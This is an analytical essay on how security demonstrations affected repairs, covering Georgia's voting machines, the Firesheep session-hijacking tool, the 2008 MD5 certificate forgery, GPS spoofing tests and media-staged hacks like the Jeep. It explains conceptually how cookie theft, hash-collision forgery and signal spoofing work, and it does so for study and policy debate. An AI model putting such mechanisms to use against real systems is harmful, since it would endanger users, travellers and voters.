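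Under the new system, a touchscreen prints a paper ballot listing the voter's choices and a QR code, a square pattern that holds the same information. The scanner counts the votes from the code, which voters cannot read. J. Alex Halderman, who had worked on both the Princeton and Indian studies, examined the touchscreen for voters suing the state. In a July 2021 report, he showed that an attacker with a few minutes' access could install software that changed the printed codes. An attacker who controlled a county's central election computer could spread the software to many touchscreens.

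The judge kept the report sealed for almost two years. In June 2022, the cybersecurity agency CISA published an advisory listing nine vulnerabilities in the Dominion equipment. It recommended that election offices install updates and tighten their controls, and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws in an election. But CISA could not order Georgia to act. When an updated version won federal certification in 2023, Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, said the state would not install it until after the 2024 election because of the work needed to update equipment in all 159 counties.

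In 2024, Georgia's legislature banned QR codes from the official count starting in July 2026. It did not find a replacement in time, and in June 2026 it postponed the change until 2028. Some voting-rights activists supported a delay because they feared confusion at the midterms, according to *Georgia's QR codes for counting votes will remain for midterms* (Thanawala and Brumback, 2026).

Halderman's findings were only part of the pressure for the ban. *Georgia lawmakers punt fight over voting machines to 2028* (Groves, 2026) describes a six-year dispute fuelled by President Trump and his allies' verbal attacks on the touchscreens. The secretary of state must certify any replacement system. In the November 2026 race for that office, the Republican candidate preferred hand-marked ballots and the Democrat favoured machines.

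### How realistic is the access?

Diebold called the Princeton study "unrealistic and inaccurate", saying the researchers had used old software and ignored the seals and procedures that protect real machines. Princeton CITP's *Refuting Diebold's Response* answers that the software had been used in national elections and that the main attack did not require removing a screw. County officials in California objected that Bowen's teams had source code and no poll workers watching them. In Georgia, officials relied on a study Dominion had commissioned from MITRE, a research organisation, which judged Halderman's attacks impractical on the assumption that officials would keep strict control of the equipment.

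Attackers can often get the physical access that these demonstrations require, and a dishonest insider has it as part of the job. Feldman and colleagues noted that some US poll workers took machines home the night before an election. Rotterdam kept about 400 Nedap machines in an old building without an alarm. In January 2021, officials in Coffee County, Georgia, let outsiders copy the state's election software.

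The officials have a stronger argument about scale. Indian machines recorded an average of about 300 votes each in 2009. If each false display moved 50 votes from one candidate to another, it would change the margin by 100, so overturning a lead of 10,000 would take just over 100 machines. Someone would have to install all those displays without being caught. A virus or a compromised central computer would greatly reduce that work, which is why these were the most serious findings in the American studies. None of the demonstrations shows that anyone has stolen a real election this way.

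Officials also worry that demonstrations damage trust. India's commission and its experts treated questions about the machines as attacks on the commission's integrity. The worry is reasonable in Georgia, where people have used real flaws to support false claims that the 2020 election was stolen. Less than two weeks before early voting began in October 2026, the director of the State Election Board asked the Trump administration to examine the machines, as Groves (2026) reported in *Georgia board asks Trump administration to investigate voting machines*.

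But secrecy would not have answered those claims. Georgia's best answer in 2020 was a hand count of about five million paper ballots, which confirmed the winner. Without paper ballots, officials could only have asked the public to trust them.

### Why some authorities moved faster

| Place | Starting point | Main decision | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | First reports from the state's teams, July 2007 | Touchscreens restricted, August 2007 | 1 week |
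| Netherlands | Television demonstration, October 2006 | Sdu machines suspended, then paper everywhere, May 2008 | 4 weeks; 19 months |
| Virginia | DEF CON, July 2017 | Paperless machines decertified, September 2017 | 6 weeks |
| Germany | Federal election, September 2005 | Machines ruled unconstitutional, March 2009 | 3½ years |
| India | Researchers' paper, April 2010 | Paper records in every constituency, 2019 | 9 years |
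| Georgia | Halderman's report, July 2021 | QR-code ban postponed to 2028 | Over 5 years, unresolved |

The fastest authorities could withdraw approval without waiting for a new law. Georgia's secretary of state also certifies voting systems, but did not act as quickly. Raffensperger's office had chosen the Dominion system only two years before Halderman's report, and India's commission had helped design its own machines. Bowen was restricting machines that others had bought, which made them easier to condemn.

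Approaching elections hurried officials in California, the Netherlands and Virginia, but gave Georgia a reason to wait in both 2023 and 2026. Much of the difference was in what voters could use instead of the machines. The Dutch could go back to hand-counted paper because a national election there usually has a single contest. American ballots often have dozens, so a county without enough scanners cannot easily switch to paper. Georgia had scanners and could have printed ballots for voters to mark by hand, but its lawmakers did not agree on that change.

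Cost slowed the larger replacements. India had nearly 1.4 million machines, which cost about $200 each. In the United States, Congress gave the states $380 million for election security in 2018, mainly in response to Russian interference, and many spent part of it on machines with paper records. Roughly one American vote in five had no paper record in 2016. The share fell to about one in twenty in 2020 and one in fifty in 2024, when Louisiana was the only state still using paperless machines statewide. A Texas law gave counties until September 2026 to replace their paperless machines, so the share of votes with a paper record was probably a little higher in that year's midterms.

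These figures include Georgia's ballots as paper ballots, even though the scanners read a code that voters cannot check. If an attacker changed only the code, a hand count of the printed names would reveal it. If the attacker changed the names as well, the state would depend on voters noticing the change before they handed in their ballots.

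## Firesheep and the measured spread of HTTPS

In October 2010, a free browser add-on called Firesheep let people with no training take over the Facebook or Twitter account of anyone on the same open Wi-Fi network. State officials had withdrawn their approval of insecure voting machines, but no authority could do the same for websites, so each site's owner had to decide whether to encrypt its pages. The spread of this fix is unusually well documented because browser makers later measured how many sites adopted it, but their figures do not cover the first years after Firesheep.

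### Why an encrypted login was not enough

When a user logs in, a website sends the browser a session cookie, a string of characters that the browser returns with every later request. The site treats whoever presents the cookie as the logged-in user. Someone who copies it can therefore read the user's messages and post in their name without knowing the password.

HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's basic protocol, HTTP, hides the cookie from other people on the network. In 2010, many large sites used HTTPS only for the login. This protected the password, but the browser then sent the cookie unencrypted with every page request, and any laptop within range of an open Wi-Fi network could pick it up.

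*Firesheep, a day later*, a post by Firesheep's creators on the blog codebutler, explained why users could do little about this. A news page with a Facebook "Like" button made the browser send the Facebook cookie. Logging out of Twitter or Amazon did not cancel the session on the company's servers, so a stolen cookie still worked. Even Dropbox, which encrypted all its pages, leaked cookies when a user typed its address without "https", because the browser's first request was unencrypted.

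### A tool that anyone could use

On 24 October 2010, software developer Eric Butler and security consultant Ian Gallagher presented Firesheep, a Firefox add-on that collected cookies from the surrounding network, at a conference in San Diego. According to Populi's *Firesheep causes a stir* (2010), logging in as someone else took three or four clicks. In *Releasing Firesheep* (2010), the journalist Fratto described hijacking his wife's Facebook session after spending three minutes downloading and installing the add-on.

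People downloaded Firesheep more than 129,000 times in just over a day and more than 339,000 times within days, according to eWeek's *New Twitter Session Hijacking Tool Follows Firesheep*.

Researchers had published papers and tools for this attack since at least 2004, including the paired programs Ferret and Hamster in 2007 and a tool aimed at Facebook in 2009. By Butler and Gallagher's account, each tool got some press and then very little changed. Firesheep exploited the same weakness but had a much simpler interface, so a reporter could try it on a colleague, and a company could no longer reply that the attack took an expert. It was also an unusual staged demonstration because Butler had no control over who repeated it or whose accounts they used.

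### What four large services did

The table shows when each service let users encrypt everything and when it made this the default.

| Service | Option | Default | Default relative to Firesheep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 2008 | January 2010 | 9 months before |
| Hotmail | November 2010 | By November 2012 | No more than 25 months after |
| Twitter | March 2011 | February 2012 | 16 months after |
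| Facebook | January 2011 | November 2012 in North America; all users by July 2013 | 25 to 33 months after |

Firesheep cannot explain Gmail's switch to HTTPS by default. In June 2009, 37 academics had urged Google to make the change, according to Silicon Republic's *Gmail goes HTTPS by default* (2010). Schillace (2010) wrote in *Default https access for Gmail* that Google had left the choice to users because encryption could slow down their mail, but decided to switch everyone after studying the slowdown for several months. Prince (2010) noted that the change also followed news of attempts to break into the accounts of Chinese human rights activists. Butler and Gallagher later cited Gmail as evidence that full encryption was practical for other sites.

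Hotmail's full-session SSL option arrived just over two weeks after Firesheep, and SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft 'fixes' Hotmail with an unusable fix* (2010) treated it as a response to the tool. But Microsoft had announced the feature in June, according to *Hotmail adds full-session SSL for more secure webmail* (2010), so Firesheep can at most have sped up its release. The option stopped some of Microsoft's own mail programs from connecting. Softpedia (2011) reported that just over two million people had turned it on by July 2011, a tiny share of Hotmail's hundreds of millions of users.

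The evidence that Firesheep prompted changes is stronger for Twitter and Facebook. Twitter (2011) recommended its new setting especially for unsecured Wi-Fi, where Firesheep worked best. Facebook's announcement, *Building More Secure Applications for Users* (Rice, 2011), also mentioned public networks. However, *Facebook Pushes Social Authentication, HTTPS to Bolster Security* (Prince, 2011) reported that Facebook had already used the feature in responding to a government crackdown on dissidents in Tunisia. That real threat to its users could have prompted the option without Firesheep. *Facebook Adopts Secure Web Pages By Default* (Schwartz, 2012) said that Firesheep drove the move to default encryption "in large part", but cited nobody at the companies who said so.

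Facebook took a long time to make HTTPS the default for practical reasons. Setting up an encrypted connection could require two extra exchanges between the browser and Facebook's servers. For a user in Jakarta, each exchange took about 300 milliseconds, so the two added 0.6 seconds before anything loaded. Facebook installed equipment closer to its users to shorten the delay, and gave outside developers 150 days to make their apps work with HTTPS.

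Facebook's *Secure browsing by default* (2013) also shows how much the default mattered. Adoption reached about 35% while HTTPS was optional. After the company turned it on for everyone, nearly all traffic to its main site and 80% of traffic to its mobile site used HTTPS.

### How much of the rise came after Firesheep

No browser maker published comparable figures for the whole web in 2010. The Chrome series in *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) begins in July 2014, nearly four years after Firesheep. The last row of the table comes from *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025), and the other rows come from Felt and colleagues.

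| What used HTTPS | Earlier share | Later share |
|---|---|---|
| Web traffic on one network link in Japan | About 20%, January 2014 | About 40%, January 2017 |
| 100 leading non-Google sites, by default | 24%, February 2016 | 44%, February 2017 |
| About a million sites, by default | 5%, April 2016 | 10%, February 2017 |
| Page loads in Chrome | 30–45%, 2015 | 95–99%, around 2020 |

At least 50 percentage points of the rise in Chrome therefore came after the start of 2015. By then, websites faced much stronger pressures to adopt HTTPS than Firesheep, a four-year-old add-on. In 2013, Edward Snowden had revealed mass surveillance of internet traffic by the US National Security Agency. Gmail removed the option to turn off encryption in March 2014, and Lidzborski (2014), in *Staying at forefront of email security*, promised that nobody could listen in on messages travelling to and from Google.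 Let's Encrypt, which issues the certificates that HTTPS requires, made them free and automatic, and had more than 20 million in use by January 2017. Early that year, Chrome and Firefox began warning people about to enter passwords or card numbers on unencrypted pages.

Felt and colleagues credit Let's Encrypt and website-building services such as Squarespace with the growth of HTTPS among smaller sites. For the leading sites, they point to public demand and new browser features that worked only over HTTPS.

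A rough estimate of Firesheep's share is still possible. If half of the 2015 level, or 15 to 23 percentage points, appeared between October 2010 and the Snowden disclosures in June 2013, and Firesheep caused half of that growth, it accounts for about 8 to 11 points, or roughly a tenth of encrypted page loads in 2020. The first assumption is generous, because the 2015 level also includes sites that used HTTPS before Firesheep and everything that followed Snowden. Firesheep's share in the first two years would be smaller, since Facebook had not yet made HTTPS the default.

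The true figure could be close to zero if Facebook and Twitter would have acted anyway. It could also be higher, because Thompson, Savage and colleagues (2018) found that a few popular sites account for most encrypted browsing, and Firesheep put pressure on such sites. But crediting the tool with most of the change would be hard to defend.

### Chrome's warning in 2026

After 2020, the share of encrypted page loads in Chrome hardly rose. In October 2025, Thompson and colleagues announced that Chrome would start asking users for permission before opening a public site without HTTPS. More than 99% of page loads on Android and Mac already used HTTPS, as did 98% on Windows. These figures exclude private addresses, such as those of home routers and office networks. In a trial, the typical user saw less than one warning a week.

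The change took effect on schedule, and *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) confirmed on 21 October that it was on by default for all users. The older "Not Secure" label appeared only after the browser had connected, too late to protect data already sent. Users can still click past the new warning or turn it off.

### The forged certificate of 2008

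Firesheep's effect is hard to isolate because many site owners acted over many years. An earlier demonstration, which attacked HTTPS itself, produced a response within hours.

A browser confirms that it has reached the real site by checking a certificate signed by a certificate authority, an organisation that browser makers trust to verify who owns a site. The authority signs a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the certificate's contents. If two certificates have the same hash, called a collision, the signature on one is also valid for the other.

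MD5, a common hash function, produces 128-bit hashes, so finding a collision by trial and error should take about 2^64 attempts. In 2004, researchers published a collision found by a much faster method. By 2007, researchers could make certificates for two different identities collide. Yet six certificate authorities were still using MD5 in 2008. For *MD5 considered harmful today*, Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues (2008) collected about 30,000 certificates from trusted authorities and found that about 9,000 used MD5. RapidSSL had issued 97% of those.

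The team prepared two certificates with the same hash, one for an ordinary website and one that would give its holder the powers of a certificate authority. RapidSSL would sign only the first, and it would add a serial number and a start time that the team had to predict days in advance. They could predict both because RapidSSL numbered its certificates in sequence and issued each one exactly six seconds after the customer clicked to buy. The team bought certificates until the counter was just below the number they needed, then placed the final order at the right second.

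The researchers computed the collision on about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles in roughly 2^51 steps, thousands of times fewer than trial and error would need. They failed on three weekends before succeeding on the fourth, and spent $657 on certificates. They then copied RapidSSL's signature onto the second certificate, which all common browsers would have accepted. With it, they could vouch for a fake copy of any website.

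The team presented the forgery in Berlin on 30 December 2008. Within four hours, VeriSign, RapidSSL's owner, had replaced MD5 with SHA-1 there, according to IT World Canada's *Rogue SSL certificate exploit puts VeriSign on the spot*. Stevens later wrote that all the affected authorities had stopped using MD5 within hours, which slightly overstates the speed of the change. *MD5 considered harmful today*, a mailing-list post about the talk (Rescorla, 2008), quotes VeriSign as saying that it would finish removing MD5 from its other customer certificates by the end of January, a deadline it said it had set before the talk.

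The demonstration clearly caused RapidSSL to stop selling MD5 certificates that day. But if VeriSign would have met its own deadline, the demonstration brought the change forward by only about a month. VeriSign may have missed that deadline, since it had kept selling MD5 certificates for four years after the first collisions.

The repair was also exceptionally easy. VeriSign owned most of the six brands and could change the method on its own systems, and a replacement was ready. Website owners had to do nothing, because the attack could create new false certificates but did not endanger existing ones. Facebook, by contrast, had to rebuild parts of its service and wait for other companies to update their apps.

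Sotirov and colleagues pointed out that browser makers could put pressure on certificate authorities because they decide which ones to trust. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) shows how strong that pressure has become. It announced on 3 December 2026 that Chrome would stop trusting authorities' keys that use P-256, a type of elliptic-curve cryptography, from 15 March 2027, giving authorities and websites just over three months' notice. Google cites "increased urgency" in preparing for quantum computers but no demonstrated attack.

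### Should Butler have released the tool?

Fratto thought Butler had good intentions but was wrong to release a program that made stealing sessions trivial. Krebs on Security (2010) called Firesheep a "welcome reminder" to take basic precautions on public networks.

Butler and Gallagher defended the release by saying that companies had known about the problem for years and ignored it. In their December 2010 talk, *Firesheep* (Butler and Gallagher, 2010), they noted that HTTPS had existed since 1994 to solve this problem. Skilled attackers already had tools, so they learned nothing new from the release. Butler wrote that true success would come "when Firesheep no longer works at all".

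There is no reliable count of the accounts hijacked with Firesheep. The number of downloads doesn't provide one, because many users were probably curious or, like Fratto, testing it at home. But the lack of a count is weak evidence that little harm occurred, because victims would usually notice nothing unless the intruder posted or changed something, and would have no easy way to tell which tool the intruder had used.

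The defence applies better to skilled attackers than to the hundreds of thousands of people who could suddenly carry out an attack that had been beyond their ability. The risk fell on users, who could not repair the sites. Facebook users waited three months for a setting that would protect them, and Twitter users waited nearly five. In the meantime, users who knew of another browser add-on that forced some sites to use HTTPS could install it.

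The MD5 team took much less risk. They dated their forged certificate to August 2004, so that browsers with the correct date would reject it as expired, and kept its private key secret. They published their improved method in March 2009 and the code in June, after the main authorities had stopped using MD5. They could wait because anyone could check the forgery from the two certificates, and only a few companies had to act.

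Butler needed to persuade far more companies, and earlier public tools had not persuaded them. Because those tools were hard to use, their failure does not show that he had to release an easy one. He could have let reporters hijack volunteers' accounts and given the largest sites a few months' notice before publishing the program. That might have produced the same headlines, though the sites would have faced less pressure while only Butler and a few reporters had the tool.

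## GPS spoofing: demonstrations that led to little action

A website's owner could protect its users from Firesheep by encrypting its own pages, but the weakness in GPS is in a signal that the US government broadcasts and countless companies' products rely on. In 2012 and 2013, a team from the University of Texas at Austin used false GPS signals to force a drone downwards and steer a yacht off course. Both demonstrations attracted plenty of attention, yet in late 2026 civil GPS signals still carried no proof that they were genuine, and the United States had no national backup for GPS.

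### How a receiver finds its position

Each GPS satellite continuously broadcasts the time and its own position. The signal travels at the speed of light, so a receiver can work out its distance from the satellite by measuring how long the signal took to arrive. The trip takes roughly 0.07 seconds from an orbit about 20,000 kilometres up. A timing error of one millionth of a second changes the calculated distance by 300 metres.

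The satellites carry atomic clocks, but the receiver has a cheap clock with an unknown error, b. If the receiver is at (x, y, z) and satellite i is at (xᵢ, yᵢ, zᵢ), the measured distance dᵢ is:

dᵢ = √((x − xᵢ)² + (y − yᵢ)² + (z − zᵢ)²) + cb

Here c is the speed of light. There are four unknowns, so the receiver needs signals from at least four satellites.

A GPS receiver calculates its position correctly only if the signals came from the satellites. If false signals change the delays by suitably different amounts, the receiver calculates the wrong position. If they change every delay by the same amount, the position stays right but the clock goes wrong, which matters to the phone networks, financial exchanges and power grids that take their time from GPS.

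Bhatti and Humphreys, in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, explain that civil GPS signals are easy to imitate because their format is public, they lack encryption and authentication, and most of their data is predictable. Military signals are unpredictable by design, so they are much harder to fake. Jamming, which drowns out the satellite signals with radio noise, is easier than spoofing, but a jammed receiver usually shows that it has lost the signal, while a spoofed one appears to be working normally.

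### The drone at White Sands

In December 2011, Iran captured a CIA drone, and an Iranian engineer claimed that his country had spoofed the drone's GPS. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) called the claim highly questionable because the drone should have been using the military signals. Civil drones would not have that protection, and Congress had just told the government to plan for allowing them into US airspace.

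Todd Humphreys, who led the Texas team, asked DHS whether someone could take over such a drone. DHS offered him a chance to find out, according to Inside GNSS's *Homeland Security Under Pressure to Take a Greater Role in GPS Anti-Spoofing*. On 19 June 2012, at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, an unmodified drone of a type suited to police work hovered about 60 feet above the ground. From a hilltop 620 metres away, the team sent false GPS signals indicating that the drone was rising, and the autopilot responded by descending. The drone had an altimeter and did not use GPS readings of its height, but the false signals still misled it because its software used GPS to estimate its vertical speed.

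The researchers owned the drone, knew where it was, and controlled it only briefly, with a safety pilot ready to take over. Shepard and colleagues wrote that steering a drone precisely by spoofing is difficult, though crashing one is not. An anonymous expert told Inside GNSS that the test would be very hard to repeat in the real world. The equipment cost less than $1,000, according to Marine Corps Times' *School ‘Spoofs’ Drone, Warns of Hijackings* (2012), but Shepard and colleagues thought the average hacker could not build a similar device from scratch. They estimated that more than 100 university researchers worldwide could do so within a year. They also warned that a cheap commercial signal simulator could disrupt a drone, though not take it over smoothly.

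### The yacht in the Mediterranean

In June 2013, the team tried the method on the White Rose of Drachs, a 65-metre yacht sailing from Monaco to Rhodes. About 30 miles off Italy, two students on the upper deck sent false signals towards the ship's antennas. According to UT Austin News' *Spoofing a Superyacht at Sea* (2013), the yacht seemed to be drifting off its line, so the crew corrected its course, and each correction took it further from its intended route. The people on board could feel the ship turn, but the electronic chart showed a straight line, and no alarm sounded.

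The yacht ended up about 700 metres from the position its instruments showed. An error of that size matters little in open water but could put a ship on the rocks near a harbour. The attackers were on board with the captain's permission, so the test did not show that they could have done the same from another vessel. The instrument that measures speed through the water was also out of order.

Bhatti and Humphreys later ran the yacht's data through a program that compared GPS with the compass and an assumed speed. The program caught the attack in most runs when the false drift was fast. A slow drift looked like an ocean current, and the program didn't detect the attack until the yacht was more than 200 metres off course. Bhatti and Humphreys doubted that any program using a ship's standard navigation instruments could do much better, so a software update alone would not have solved the problem.

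### What followed in Washington

A month after the drone test, Humphreys testified to a House subcommittee. In *Taking It to the House* (2012), he warned that there was no "quick, easy, and cheap fix". He recommended that non-recreational civil drones over 18 pounds and important GPS equipment in critical infrastructure be required to resist spoofing, and that DHS pay to develop a digital signature for civil GPS signals. DHS refused to attend the hearing, and the subcommittee's chairman, Michael McCaul, called its lack of attention "incomprehensible".

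The proposed drone rule was modest and would not have applied to the drone at White Sands, which weighed about 10 pounds. Even so, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did not require small commercial drones to resist spoofing when it issued rules for them in 2016.

Later measures dealt mainly with what to do when GPS fails or cannot be trusted.

| Date | Measure | What it required | Result by late 2026 |
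|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | National Timing Resilience and Security Act | The Department of Transportation must set up a land-based backup for GPS timing within two years, if Congress provides the money | No national system |
| February 2020 | Executive Order 13905 | Federal agencies must produce guidance, test for weaknesses and consider adding requirements to their contracts | Guidance that private companies may ignore |

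The United States had a backup for GPS until 2010, when the Coast Guard shut down Loran-C, a network of ground-based radio transmitters that helped ships find their position. Campaigners were pressing for an upgraded version, eLoran, before the Texas demonstrations, so the demonstrations did not start the movement behind the 2018 law, though they probably gave it a useful example. The law covered only timing, which would not by itself have helped the yacht.

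The Department of Transportation tested 11 possible technologies in 2020, and in 2024 it awarded about $7 million to nine companies for further trials. Congress did not fund the building of a national system. In June 2026, a House subcommittee was still discussing what could complement GPS for positioning, navigation and timing (PNT), according to Inside GNSS's *Congress Weighs the State of U.S. PNT* (2026). That December, the Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation, an advocacy group, was still arguing for a domestic backup in *GPS Backup at Home* (2026).

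### Galileo's signed data

Europe has done roughly what Humphreys asked DHS to do. Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, now lets receivers check that its navigation data is genuine. Each satellite sends a short code with the data, computed with a secret key, and releases the key shortly afterwards. The receiver uses that key to check the code, and uses a public key to confirm that the secret key came from Galileo. A spoofer who invents new data cannot produce the right code before the secret key is released.

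Designers drew up the first plans for this service, called OSNMA, in 2013, and it became operational on 24 July 2025, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026). Test broadcasts began in November 2021, according to EUSPA's *From Testing to Operations*. The plans came after the drone test, so the Texas team may have influenced them, but the official history does not mention any such influence.

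OSNMA is only a partial architectural fix, because it authenticates the data but not the signal's arrival time, which the receiver uses to calculate distance. An attacker who relays genuine signals with altered delays may still mislead a receiver that has no other defences. A planned second service would authenticate the ranging signal, but neither service can stop jamming.

*OSNMA success stories and new support tools* (Catalano, 2026) lists more than 20 receiver models with OSNMA. One manufacturer is u-blox, which made the receiver in the White Sands drone. Uptake of OSNMA varies greatly between uses.

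| Use | Position in 2026 | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tachographs, which record truck and bus drivers' hours | About 2 million units | Compulsory in newly registered EU trucks and buses since December 2025 |
| Timing equipment for phone networks, power grids and finance | Fewer than 20,000 units | A European technical standard includes it |
| Aircraft | An international aviation panel has endorsed it | Awaiting final approval |
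| Ships | Early projects; Romania requires it in new patrol vessels | Awaiting a decision by the International Maritime Organization |

There is about one of these tachographs or timing units for every 2,000 of Galileo's more than four billion users. Catalano names higher energy use, a slower first position fix and the restriction to Galileo's own data as obstacles. The Service Centre plans to remove the last obstacle by having Galileo authenticate GPS navigation data too. Europe may therefore provide a check on civil GPS data before the United States does.

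### Interference with ships and aircraft

When Bhatti and Humphreys wrote up the yacht test, they knew of no confirmed malicious spoofing attack. An early sign that this was changing came in June 2017, when at least 20 ships in the Black Sea reported that their receivers had placed them at an airport. C4ADS, a research group in Washington, later counted nearly 10,000 suspected spoofing incidents in Russia, Crimea and Syria between 2016 and 2018.

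Aircraft now encounter GPS spoofing every day. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* cites a regional report in which the International Civil Aviation Organization counted 36,253 interference events between January 2023 and September 2024, including 10,497 spoofing events. A separate working group estimated that about 41,000 flights encountered spoofing in one month of 2024. The datasets differ, but the gap suggests that crews report only a small share of incidents.

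The problem continued in 2025 and 2026. Inside GNSS's *Galileo Leads the Way in GNSS Spoofing Protection with OSNMA* described daily position errors of hundreds of kilometres, especially near the Baltic, the Black Sea and parts of the Middle East. In February 2026, Catalano reported hundreds of spoofing events a day on shipping routes. That June, BNN.LV's *GPS signāla traucējumi Latvijas gaisa telpā saglabājas augstā līmenī* reported hundreds of GPS disruptions in Latvian airspace. Humphreys's laboratory now helps to trace real interference. With Stanford researchers, it traced one powerful signal to satellites. Goward's *Russia Has Been Jamming GPS from Space Since 2019* (2026) attributes that signal to Russia.

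On 14 May 2026, a medical plane crashed in New Mexico, close to the site of the drone test, killing four people. The crash came after the US military had jammed GPS from White Sands, according to Iowa Public Radio's *How GPS jamming and drones are creating new threats for civilian aviation* (2026). A warning about the jamming was available to the pilots beforehand. ABC News' *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (2026) reports that a controller had the jamming stopped, then allowed it to resume when the pilots said they could see the airport. Investigators have not yet identified the cause, and the loss of GPS alone should not bring down a plane.

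### Did real incidents achieve more?

Real incidents have led to more practical changes than the demonstrations did, but most of the changes are workarounds. In April 2024, after interference forced two flights to turn back, Finnair suspended its service to Tartu, Estonia, for about a month so that the airport could introduce a landing procedure that did not need GPS.

In 1995, the cruise liner Royal Majesty lost its GPS signal because an antenna cable came loose. The crew did not notice, and the ship drifted 31 kilometres off its route and ran aground near Nantucket. Bhatti and Humphreys report that after the accident, ships' systems began to show a lost signal more clearly and a second receiver became standard. Neither change helps against spoofing, because the signal never seems to disappear and both receivers accept the same false one.

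Work on Galileo's authentication began in 2013, before the recent wave of incidents, so it cannot be a response to them. The incidents have probably increased demand for it, especially in shipping. Even daily attacks have not led the United States to build a national backup for GPS. Ryan (2026) reported in *GAO Flags FAA Jamming, Spoofing Gaps* that the FAA still had no continuous monitoring for jamming that affects aviation communications. The government has also abolished its national advisory board on navigation and timing, according to RNTF's *Outstanding Podcast* (2026).

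### Why so little changed

It was reasonable in 2012 to doubt that many attackers could do what the Texas team had done, but that doubt cannot explain the lack of a fix in 2026, when spoofing affects ships and aircraft every day. Better proof would probably not have made much difference. Like the Jeep hack, the demonstrations used real equipment, required no physical contact and received wide publicity, and officials had arranged the drone test themselves.

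One obstacle is that no single manufacturer is responsible for the vulnerability to GPS spoofing. The drone's manufacturer bought its receiver from u-blox, and u-blox relied on a signal from the US government. Recalling the drone would not have protected the yacht. The number of manufacturers explains the weak response among receiver makers better than it explains the government's inaction, because the government controlled the signal and could have added a signature to it.

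The lack of action on GPS probably has more to do with who runs the system and who pays for civil improvements than with its being free or having a separate, protected military signal. Galileo is also free and has an encrypted service for governments, but it is a civilian programme, while the US military operates GPS. RNTF says that US policy makes the Department of Transportation pay for civil upgrades, but that the White House budget office has regularly blocked the money on the grounds that "GPS is a DOD system". RNTF campaigns for more spending, so its account is not neutral. However, Shepard and colleagues similarly wrote in 2012 that proposals to sign civil GPS signals were making no progress for lack of dedicated funds.

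The huge number of receivers already in use slows any change. Aircraft are the hardest case because regulators can take years to approve new equipment. RNTF complains that regulators consider the risk of installing something faulty but not the risk of flying without protection in the meantime. Outside aviation, old equipment is a weaker excuse. ESA's *Galileo vs. spoofing* says many receivers need only new software to use OSNMA, and manufacturers could have built it into far more new models.

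Receiver manufacturers have little reason to add protection against spoofing when customers do not ask for it. The manufacturer pays for the extra development, and the user gets a device that may start more slowly and use more power. Much of the benefit goes to other people, such as the crew of a nearby ship or the customers of a power company. Tachographs are the main exception because the EU made authentication compulsory. It could not leave the choice to truck operators, since some of them would benefit from false records of their drivers' locations.

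## Whether publicity speeds repair: press partnerships and statistical studies

The Texas drone and yacht demonstrations made news around the world, yet civil GPS signals are no harder to imitate than they were in 2012. FCA US, by contrast, filed its recall two days after WIRED's article on the Jeep. Publicity may make a repair more likely or faster, but it doesn't guarantee one. The evidence comes from a few demonstrations that reached the public through journalists, and from studies of how quickly people fixed large numbers of ordinary software flaws.

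### Who controlled the details

A journalist gives a demonstrator an audience and an outside witness, but somebody has to decide how much to reveal.

| Broadcast or article | Who controlled the details | Product named? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch television, voting machines, 2006 | The campaigners | Yes | Seals and new chips within weeks; paper ballots from 2008 |
| CNN, generator, 2007 | CNN, which withheld details at the government's request | No | Congressional hearing and a survey of utilities |
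| NOVA, GM car, 2012 | The university researchers | No; tape over the logo | No visible response |
| *60 Minutes*, GM car, 2015 | The university researchers | No; tape over the logo | No visible response; GM was already sending out its repair |
| WIRED, Jeep, 2015 | Miller and Valasek | Yes | Recall within two days |
| *60 Minutes*, phone network, 2016 | The researchers | No; the US carrier stayed anonymous | Official inquiry and voluntary advice |

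The authorities acted fastest in the two cases where the audience learned the product's name, Nedap and Jeep. Naming the product may have helped, but each case also involved a single identifiable maker and an official who could put pressure on it. The two programmes on GM showed the same car, so they hardly count as separate evidence.

CNN's *Mouse click could plunge city into darkness, experts say* (2007) had no manufacturer to name, because the weakness lay in how utilities protected their breakers. It quoted Robert Jamison, a DHS official, as saying that "a lot of risk has been taken off the table". Viewers had no way to check this, and FERC's later review of utilities suggested that it was too optimistic. The story also included an economist's estimate that a three-month blackout across a third of the country would cost $700 billion, a scale of damage far beyond what destroying one generator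 could establish. CNN withheld the technical details at the government's request but still reported the frightening scenarios and the official reassurance.

### The Jeep on the public highway

The WIRED drive drew attention partly because it was dangerous. An NPR story carried by GBH quotes Greenberg's account of losing his accelerator on a long overpass with no shoulder. Cars lined up behind him and an 18-wheeler approached in his mirror. He rolled down an exit ramp and regained control by restarting the engine.

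Critics pointed out that the other drivers had not agreed to take part. The news site Fusion called the drive a "really, really dumb stunt", and one viewer apparently called the police, Hackett reported. Miller said in WIRED's video that the team had worked "in as safe a way as we could". Robert Graham, a security researcher, defended the drive, saying the risk was small and the benefits very large. Hackett thought the researchers could have used a deserted parking lot or a test track, but he considered the car industry's poor security the greater danger.

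Graham's defence compares the drive with having no demonstration, but it should be compared with the same attack on the same named Jeep, filmed on a closed track. Miller could answer that nobody had cared when television showed a hacked car on a closed course, but that programme had hidden the make. In 2013 he and Valasek had shown attacks on a named Ford and Toyota, but only with a laptop plugged into each car. Nobody had tried a remote attack on a named car in a closed setting, so the evidence doesn't show that the highway was necessary. The critics have the stronger argument, because the drive put strangers at risk for an uncertain gain in attention.

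Some of the apparent response also began before the article was published. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced a car security bill on the day the article appeared, so they must have been working on it beforehand. Congress never passed the bill.

### A congressman's phone calls

In April 2016, *60 Minutes* aired a simple demonstration with a powerful volunteer, and the programme could reach a huge audience of people at risk. Attackers still exploit the same system more than ten years later.

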